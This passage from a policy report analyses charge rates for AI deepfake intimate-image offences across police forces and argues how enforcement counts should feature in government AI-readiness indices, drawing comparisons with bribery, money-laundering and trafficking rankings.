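| Cheshire | 907 | 94 | 10.4% |
| Norfolk | 929 | 78 | 8.4% |
| Greater Manchester | 2,917 | 105 | 3.6% |
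| Devon and Cornwall | 1,384 | 41 | 3.0% |
| Durham | 545 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Dyfed-Powys | 112 | 1 | 0.9% |

The wording of the offences is the same everywhere, so it can't explain these differences, but it could still explain why the rate is low in every force.

Chance explains some of the variation, particularly in Dyfed-Powys. At the average rate, that force would have had about five charges from its 112 offences, with roughly a 3% chance of one or none. With 25 forces on the list, one such result isn't surprising. Cheshire would have had about 43 charges at the average rate but had 94, which chance can't plausibly explain. It is therefore fairer to compare Cheshire with a force such as Durham, whose rate is about a quarter of Cheshire's, than with Dyfed-Powys.

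A force that records every weak complaint will have a lower charge rate than one that records only strong cases. But Cheshire police, who serve about 1.1 million people, and Durham police, who serve about 640,000, recorded offences at similar rates, a little over 80 per 100,000 residents. Dyfed-Powys recorded only about a quarter as many per resident, so it may be losing cases before they become crime records. Its charge rate wouldn't include those cases.

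The mix of offences isn't an obvious explanation either. Eight forces, including Cheshire and Dyfed-Powys, said their figures included threats to share images. Together they charged 4.5% of offences, compared with 5.0% for the other 17.

Police practice may well be the explanation. Cheshire's officers may seize phones sooner, keep more victims involved or know the offence better. Forces also buy their technology separately, and *Police.AI*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that buying it centrally would give them more equal access to tools. Nobody appears to have published an account of what Cheshire does differently, and Jones asks the national policing centre for violence against women to investigate.

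A few prolific offenders could also explain the result. Cheshire had about 50 more charges than expected, which could come from two or three men with 20 victims each. Local prosecutors may also apply the evidence test differently, and a force whose reports have risen recently will have more unfinished cases. Three more figures would settle much of this: the number of people charged in each force, the charges in each year, and the number of cases lost to withdrawal or weak evidence. If Cheshire has charged many different people every year and fewer of its victims withdraw than in Durham, other forces should copy its methods.

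### Whether a new offence helps

If Parliament had created another AI offence and recorded intimate-image cases in the 25 forces had risen by 20%, the current charge rate would have produced about 210 extra charges over the whole period. If every force had instead matched Cheshire's rate on the offences already recorded, there would have been about 1,200 extra charges. The second figure is optimistic, since Cheshire's rate may depend partly on luck or on its particular cases. The calculation still suggests that creating more offences will mainly produce more unfinished investigations where most cases are dropped after police have identified a suspect.

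Recent experience in England also suggests this. In January 2024, Parliament removed the requirement to prove an intent to cause distress. If that requirement had been the main obstacle, the charge rate should have jumped. There is no sign yet of a large improvement, though unfinished cases may hide part of any increase.

Parliament can close a gap in the law by creating a new offence, as it did for the sharing of fakes in January 2024. Cases under a separate offence can also be counted. Burton and colleagues accept that legislation may deter criminals in the long term, but they want investigators to have better tools now.

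The strongest argument for a new law is that it can make someone else responsible and so avoid the step where cases drop out. A ban on nudify tools, for example, targets the developer instead of anonymous users. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office adds in its court filing that laws against sharing the images act only after the harm has happened.

Minnesota's approach works on xAI because xAI is an American company with a great deal to lose. It would do much less against the operators of a site like Clothoff, who allegedly use fake names and addresses. The approach also restricts altered pictures of consenting adults, although the state argues that they can take a nude photograph instead. A new law is therefore worth its drawbacks when it removes a specific obstacle found in the case records. The table lists the obstacles and what might remove them.

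| Where cases disappear | Evidence to look for | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any case can start | No provision fits, or courts dismiss suits | Gap in the law, or an immunity such as Section 230 | Amend the law, or bring a test case |
| Between harm and report | Surveys find many victims, police receive few reports | Shame, fear of blame, or no knowledge of the image | Helplines, simpler reporting, campaigns |
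| Between report and police record | Audited calls describe crimes that police didn't record | Officers misunderstand the law | Training and regular audits |
| Between record and suspect | Many cases with no named suspect | Anonymous accounts, foreign platforms that don't answer | Treaties, faster data requests, action against toolmakers and payment firms |
| Between suspect and a case the victim supports | Many withdrawals | Pressure from the suspect, delay, poor treatment | Specialist support workers, early protection |
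| Between a supported case and a charge | Evidence fails although the victim cooperates | Late seizure of devices, too few specialists | Early seizure, more forensic staff |
| At the prosecutor's decision | Strong cases declined | Prosecutors take only the most serious | Use local charges for smaller cases |
| Between the case and the count | Case files mention AI but the charges don't | Charge substitution, no AI flag | Search case files, add a flag |
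| Nowhere, because the harm is rare or has fallen | Independent measures of harm are low or falling | Few offenders, or successful prevention | Keep measuring the harm; more cases may be unnecessary |

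## Whether enforcement counts should measure a government's readiness

A **readiness metric** is meant to measure whether a government can act on AI harms. Organisations that publish such metrics look mostly at laws, strategies and committees. Enforcement cases are an obvious addition because they record what officials have done, but a low count has many possible causes, including successful prevention. Ranking governments by their cases could therefore mislead as badly as ranking them by their laws.

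### What the AI indexes count

The widest survey, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), scored 135 countries and jurisdictions out of 100 on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. It found some form of commitment to responsible AI in 128 of them, but the average score was about 35.

Policies on 17 topics, such as children's rights and public procurement, make up 60% of the score. Another 30% comes from general conditions such as the rule of law and the share of low-carbon energy, on which a country can score well without doing anything about AI. The remaining 10% reflects the work of civil society organisations.

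The policy scores cover practice as well as documents. Where a government had a framework on a topic, researchers looked for evidence that officials were carrying it out, and found it in 55% of cases. The evidence could be a budget, an audit, a public register or a training programme. Training courses and workshops were the most common, in 70 countries, while only 28 countries had an independent oversight body. The listed types of evidence do not include prosecutions or fines. A conviction could still raise a country's score indirectly, because for technology-enabled offences against women the researchers accepted general laws shown to have been applied to AI.

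Adams and colleagues counted European Union law, including the EU AI Act, as binding on ten of the topics. The Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceable rules since the first edition in 2024. Some of those gains come from law that nobody can enforce yet, such as the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes closer to measuring enforcement. The conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries with 130 yes-or-no questions, using public information up to August 2026. Adopting a rule does not count as implementing it, so questions about implementation require a record of action since January 2024. Assessors asked, for example, whether a regulator had penalised or banned a specific AI product, and whether it had suspended a system.

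One decision is enough for a "yes", so a country that has fined one company gets the same answer as a country that has fined 100. Rules also had to mention AI, and the assessors excluded general cybersecurity and data-protection law. Governments that prosecute AI-enabled crime under older, general offences therefore get little credit.

| What a government does | Global Index on Responsible AI | World Internet Conference assessment |
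|---|---|---|
| Passes a law on AI | Counts | Counts |
| Trains civil servants in AI | Counts | Counts |
| Fines the maker of an AI product | Not a listed type of evidence | Counts once |
| Wins a fraud conviction against a voice cloner | Not a listed type of evidence | Probably counts if a public database of AI incidents includes the case |
| Wins 100 more such convictions | No effect | No effect |

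Countries in the 24-country assessment did best on activities that happen on paper. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents. The World Internet Conference doesn't combine the results into a total or rank the countries.

A third study, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), leaves out enforcement and records individual legal provisions on general-purpose AI models in places that have no leading AI developer. Eleven of the 20 had at least one provision at every stage the study examined, from assessing risks to reporting serious incidents. Only five had more than one at every stage, and 22% of all the provisions were binding. Nearly all the bodies that evaluate AI models had no power to act on what they found. An official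 in one of the 11 could therefore claim complete coverage based on a few voluntary guidelines.

### The case for counting cases

Enforcement cases are harder to fake than policies because a conviction requires a defendant, evidence and a court, and it usually leaves a record that outsiders can check. A ministry can publish a strategy without anyone outside government cooperating. Enforcement totals can still mislead if they are based on charges instead of people, since Steve Kramer alone faced 26 charges over the fake Biden robocall.

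Cases also test whether institutions work. James Strahler's conviction under the Take It Down Act, for example, required a suburban police force to find his other victims and pass the case to the FBI. A readiness score based on training courses can't show whether a police force is able to do that.

Counts can also show that officials seldom enforce a law they say covers a harm. When officials oppose a new law because the conduct is "already illegal", anyone can ask how many people they have charged. American agencies have often been unable to answer that question about online crime in general. According to Mehta, the Justice Department had 12 long-term performance measures in 2019, and none mentioned cybercrime. The FBI did count "high-impact" internet fraud targets that it had "neutralized", but it defined neither term. Mehta wanted Congress to make the agencies publish arrest counts, partly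 because nobody can otherwise judge whether their budgets are adequate.

### The case against

An agency that wants a higher count can choose easier cases. Mehta cites the 9/11 Commission, which found that case targets in counter-terrorism could encourage agents to take easy, low-impact cases over critical ones. With sexual deepfakes, the easiest suspect is often a teenager whose classmates know what he did, and the hardest is the foreign owner of the website he used. A police force could use the resources needed to pursue one owner to charge 50 teenagers instead, and it would score higher on a simple count.

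Enforcement counts also leave out severity. In American crime statistics, a ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital counts as one offence. Similarly, a man who posts deepfakes of 90 women can appear as one defendant, the same as a man who posts a deepfake of one woman.

Rankings can also punish governments that keep honest records. The Global Index on Responsible AI contains an example, although it involves governments' own misconduct and not their enforcement. Adams and colleagues deduct up to 10% from a country's score for documented government uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass facial recognition. The published scores imply these deductions:

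| Country | Score before deduction | Deduction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 77.2 | 10% | 69.5 |
| China | 48.4 | 10% | 43.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 34.8 | 4% | 33.4 |
| Egypt | 41.3 | None | 41.3 |

Without the deductions, the Netherlands would have ranked first instead of fifth. The deductions imply that the Dutch government misuses AI as much as China's and more than Egypt's, which is hard to believe. The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms and a free press, so misuse there is much easier to document. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this bias but keep the deduction because they think a government's own conduct matters. A ranking by charge rate would have a similar bias, because police who record every complaint will have more unsolved cases.

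Case counts also leave out prevention. For example, xAI disabled Grok's nudify feature in Minnesota without any known case under the state's ban. A government that persuades banks to delay suspicious transfers might stop more voice-cloning fraud than one that jails ten fraudsters, and its case count would fall as a result.

#### When a count becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, in the 2000s the government set a target for the number of "offences brought to justice" in England and Wales. Cautions counted towards the target as well as convictions, and police could get cautions most easily from children who had committed minor offences.

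About 110,000 children entered the justice system for the first time in 2006/07. Ministers dropped the target in 2008, and over the next few years the number fell by about three quarters. Other changes contributed, including schemes that kept children out of court, but many criminologists blame the target for much of the earlier rise. About six in ten of the deepfake suspects in South Korea's 2024–25 operation were teenagers, so a similar target for AI offences could easily bring more children into the justice system.

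#### Enforcement against speech

More cases can also mean more repression, as they could under Sudan's disinformation law. In 2023 Bangladesh's law minister told parliament that the Digital Security Act of 2018 had led to about 7,000 cases. Some concerned fraud or hacking, but police also used the Act against journalists and people who criticised the government on Facebook. A ranking by case count would probably have put Bangladesh among the world's most active enforcers against online harm.

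Bangladesh has since replaced that law twice. Adams and colleagues recommend the 2025 version as a reference for other countries because it covers the use of AI to create or spread harmful content, including misinformation. The law may protect victims of sexual deepfakes, or officials may use its misinformation provisions against critics, as their predecessors did. Finding out how officials use it requires reading the individual cases, because the law's text and the number of cases don't show this.

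The risk that counting enforcement rewards abusive prosecutions varies by type of harm. Stealing money with a cloned voice is a crime in practically every country, and few people would defend it as free expression. Laws against false or offensive political content are much easier to abuse. A readiness metric should therefore cover only narrowly defined harms such as fraud, sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, and leave out cases over "misinformation". It should also record acquittals and convictions that higher courts overturn, which would make careless prosecutions visible.

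### Three older measures

International organisations and the US government have rated countries for decades on whether they enforce laws against bribery, money laundering and human trafficking. Their methods deal with some of the problems with enforcement counts and repeat others.

#### Foreign bribery

Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, grades exporting countries on whether they punish companies that bribe foreign officials. *Exporting Corruption 2022* (Dell and McDevitt, 2022) covered 47 countries from 2018 to 2021. A country earned one point for each investigation it opened, two for each ordinary case it started and four for each major one. Concluding a major case with substantial sanctions earned the most points, according to Global Trade Review's *Enforcement against cross-border bribery declines further, report finds*. The weights reduce the incentive to pick easy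 cases, though someone must decide which cases are major.

Nobody knows how many bribes companies pay, so the method uses each country's share of world exports as a substitute for the amount of harm. This makes small countries comparable with large ones but can produce odd results. Norway, with 0.6% of world exports, opened three investigations in the four years, started no new cases, and received a grade of "moderate" enforcement. The Netherlands, with 3.1%, opened 11 investigations and started two cases but received a grade of "limited". Cases that ended in the period also earn points, so these figures don't fully explain the grades. Exports are a crude substitute because selling machine tools to Denmark carries less risk of bribery than bidding for an oil concession. An AI version might use the number of internet users, which would have the same weakness.

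Only the United States and Switzerland qualified as "active" enforcers in 2022, down from seven countries in the 2018 edition. Dell and McDevitt suggest that the pandemic may explain part of the decline. They also found that most governments don't publish adequate figures, so a country that publishes little may look less active than it is.

The American record since then is the best argument for measuring enforcement. The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping* reported that Transparency International criticised the United States in February 2026 for temporarily freezing, and then degrading, enforcement of its foreign bribery law. The ban on bribing foreign officials remained law throughout, so an index of laws would have shown no change even though the only large exporter with an "active" grade had reduced its enforcement.

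The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes data that governments report under its anti-bribery convention, up to the end of 2025. The data now separate foreign bribery from related offences such as false accounting, and cases against people from cases against companies. Researchers can therefore see when prosecutors charged a bribery scheme as a different offence, which most AI statistics don't allow.

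#### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, gives each country two sets of ratings. The first, technical compliance, covers whether the country has the laws and regulations that the FATF's 40 recommendations require. The second, effectiveness, covers whether the system achieves 11 outcomes, including whether the authorities investigate money laundering and punish those responsible.

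Assessors from other countries first review the laws, which takes about four months, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists ratings for laws and results separately, so readers can see poor results even where the laws are good. According to CoinGeek, a news site about digital currency, the FATF rated 76% of countries as satisfactory on technical compliance, up from 36% in 2012, but put effectiveness at 21%.

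FATF assessors judge effectiveness by considering investigations and convictions alongside a country's particular risks, rather than calculating it from case counts. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains that this should keep attention on the most serious risks, and away from minor ones where police and prosecutors can open and win cases with less effort. The 9/11 Commission found the same problem of favouring easier cases, and an assessor who knows the country can notice it where a formula can't.

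But such judgements are slow and open to dispute. The FATF's current round of evaluations will take six years, which is much too long for AI. Critics also object that nobody has a good estimate of how much money criminals launder, so assessors can't tell whether even a system rated "effective" reduces it. Some governments have used the FATF's standards to justify restrictions on charities and campaign groups, and in 2021 the FATF began studying this and other unintended consequences.

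#### Human trafficking

The US State Department's annual trafficking report places nearly every country in one of four groups: Tier 1, Tier 2, a Tier 2 watch list and Tier 3. A law that Congress passed in 2000 requires officials to consider whether a government vigorously investigates, prosecutes, convicts and sentences traffickers. The tiers reflect a government's efforts, not the size of its trafficking problem. Governments in Tier 3 can lose some American aid.

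The law also requires officials to presume that a government isn't enforcing the law vigorously if it could supply figures on prosecutions and sentences but doesn't when asked. This removes the advantage that countries gain from secrecy in the other rankings. Because the presumption would be unfair to a poor country that can't collect the figures, Congress tied it to each government's capacity.

The report includes prosecution counts because they are available, while the number of victims is very uncertain. Governments reported about 19,000 trafficking prosecutions and 7,000 convictions worldwide for 2023, when international agencies estimated that around 27 million people were in forced labour. Forced labour and trafficking overlap but are not identical, so dividing prosecutions or convictions by the forced labour estimate would give only a very rough rate.

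Organisations that represent sex workers argue that the pressure to show results encourages police raids on brothels, in which officers arrest or deport people who never asked for rescue. Critics also object that political interests can override the numbers. In 2015 the State Department moved Malaysia out of Tier 3, although convictions there had fallen from nine to three in a year. The United States was negotiating a trade agreement with Malaysia at the time, and many members of Congress thought that explained the change. The department denied it. The Government Accountability Office later found that the report didn't clearly explain some of its rankings.

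### Two countries and three rankings

A country's rank can depend heavily on the measure used. Suppose countries A and B have the same law against sexual deepfakes. In one year, A charges 200 people over 10,000 recorded harms, and B charges 20 people over 200 recorded harms. A survey then suggests that police record half of all such harms in A but only 2% in B. A ranks higher on the number of people charged, B ranks higher on people charged per recorded harm, and A ranks higher again when the estimate includes unrecorded harms.

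| | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| People charged | 200 | 20 | A |
| Harms recorded by police | 10,000 | 200 | |
| Charges as a share of recorded harms | 2% | 10% | B |
| Share of harms that police record | 50% | 2% | |
| Estimated total harms | 20,000 | 10,000 | |
| Charges as a share of all harms | 1% | 0.2% | A |

Government A brings ten times as many charges as government B. B's charge rate is five times higher than A's, but A's is five times higher once the estimate includes unrecorded harm. The arithmetic is correct in all three comparisons.

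The last result depends heavily on the survey. A leads as long as its police record more than five times the share of harms that B's police do. If B recorded 10% instead of 2%, the two countries would tie at 1%, and if it recorded 20%, B would lead. Surveys of rare harms can easily be wrong by that much. An index should report that the two countries can't be ranked unless the plausible range for B stays below 10%.

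Better recording can also lower the charge rate while enforcement improves, as can happen in a crackdown. If B's police recorded 2,000 of the 10,000 harms and charged 60 people, B's charge rate would fall from 10% to 3%, even though they had charged three times as many people as before.

### A scorecard

Enforcement counts belong in a readiness metric, but only beside other measures that show what they mean. Six measures would cover most of the problems above:

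- **Coverage grade.** Use the four-grade scale, for one harm at a time.
- **Rate at a named stage.** Give the number of cases, the harm estimate or recorded offences used as the denominator, and a range for each. If prevention works, the harm estimate should fall, and readers can see that a drop in cases isn't neglect.
- **Time to first action.** Count the days from the date the law took effect to the first enforcement action. This is useful for new laws, which have too few cases for a rate.
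- **Staff and budget.** Record the people and money assigned to the harm in question. A total for the whole agency says little when the agency enforces dozens of laws.
- **Sanctions carried out.** Record fines collected, sentences served and images removed, since announced penalties may go unpaid.
- **Data quality.** State whether the figures separate AI cases from others, cover every police force or agency, and come with dates and search terms.

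The table applies the six measures to the US Take It Down Act as of early December 2026. It has separate columns for the federal crime of publishing deepfakes and the platforms' duty to remove images because different agencies enforce them.

| Measure | Publishing a deepfake of an adult | Removing images within 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage grade | Clear for posting on a public website | Clear for real images, arguable for deepfakes |
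| Rate at a named stage | 3 people publicly charged, number of offences unknown | No public lawsuit, number of ignored requests unknown |
| Time to first action | About five weeks | None after 200 days |
| Staff and budget | No separate figure public | At least $10 million of the FTC's 2026 budget |
| Sanctions carried out | One person in prison, with at most 2 of his 15 years due to this offence | None |
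| Data quality | Poor: no national total of similar state cases | Poor: only platforms know how many requests they receive |

Neither column contains a rate, because nobody has published a suitable denominator. The scorecard is still more informative than a single count. Federal prosecutors used the criminal part of the Act quickly but rarely, while the FTC has money to enforce the removal duty but hasn't publicly done so against a platform.

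Adding the six measures into one score would bring back the problems that the scorecard avoids. An agency with a large budget and no cases could get the same total as one with a small budget and many cases. The weights would also be arbitrary, and governments would work on whichever measure was easiest to improve. It is better to publish the measures side by side, as the FATF does with its two sets of ratings, and to compare a country mainly with its own record in earlier years.

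Scores also shouldn't automatically decide budgets or aid. Agencies would then have less reason to manipulate the figures, though they still could. Independent auditors should review a sample of cases each year, including cases that police closed without a charge, to check whether officers are choosing easy suspects or recording fewer complaints.

The scorecard can't assess a government that has just started writing its rules. For that stage, Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions that need no outcome data: who is affected, what harm officials track, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct it. They also warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which a public list of AI systems or a published plan wins people's trust before they have any binding way to challenge a decision. An index that gives credit for such documents could add to that misplaced trust.

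### What to do with a zero

A zero needs more care than any other entry because it can mean that officials did nothing, that they had nothing to act on, or that a researcher couldn't find the records. The World Internet Conference warns that failing to find evidence doesn't prove that a country lacks an arrangement, but it still marks these cases as "no" in its charts. Schwab and colleagues instead record a confirmed absence as a finding in its own right. A dataset of cases should use three entries: "0" when an official source confirms that there were no cases, "none found" when a search turned up nothing, and "not applicable" when no enforceable law covered the conduct.

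The bribery ranking recorded no cases started by China or India from 2018 to 2021 and graded both "little or no enforcement". India had no law against bribing foreign officials, so its zero reflects a gap in the law. China has had such a law since 2011, so its zero reflects a gap in either enforcement or what it publishes.

Once a zero is confirmed under a law in force, the next step is to estimate how many cases to expect at an ordinary rate. Finland also started no foreign bribery cases in those four years. Germany, with 7.4% of world exports, started six, or about 0.8 for each percentage point. At that rate Finland, with 0.4%, would have started about 0.3 cases, with a 72% chance of starting none. China, with 11.6%, would have started about nine, with a less than one in 10,000 chance of starting none. Finland's zero is therefore weak evidence of neglect. Chance is not a plausible explanation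 for China's zero, though China may have kept cases secret.

How suspicious a count of zero cases looks for Finland depends on the country chosen for comparison. France, with 3.5% of exports, started 20 cases. At the French rate, Finland would have started about 2.3 cases, and the chance of it starting none would be about 10%. At the American rate, it would have started nearly seven, and zero would look very suspicious. Researchers should compare against at least two countries and name them.

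By the rule of three, a confirmed count of zero cases becomes meaningful when the expected number is three or more. If the expected number is lower, the scorecard should show it beside the zero and draw no conclusion. Otherwise, someone should ask the agency how many complaints it received and why it closed them.
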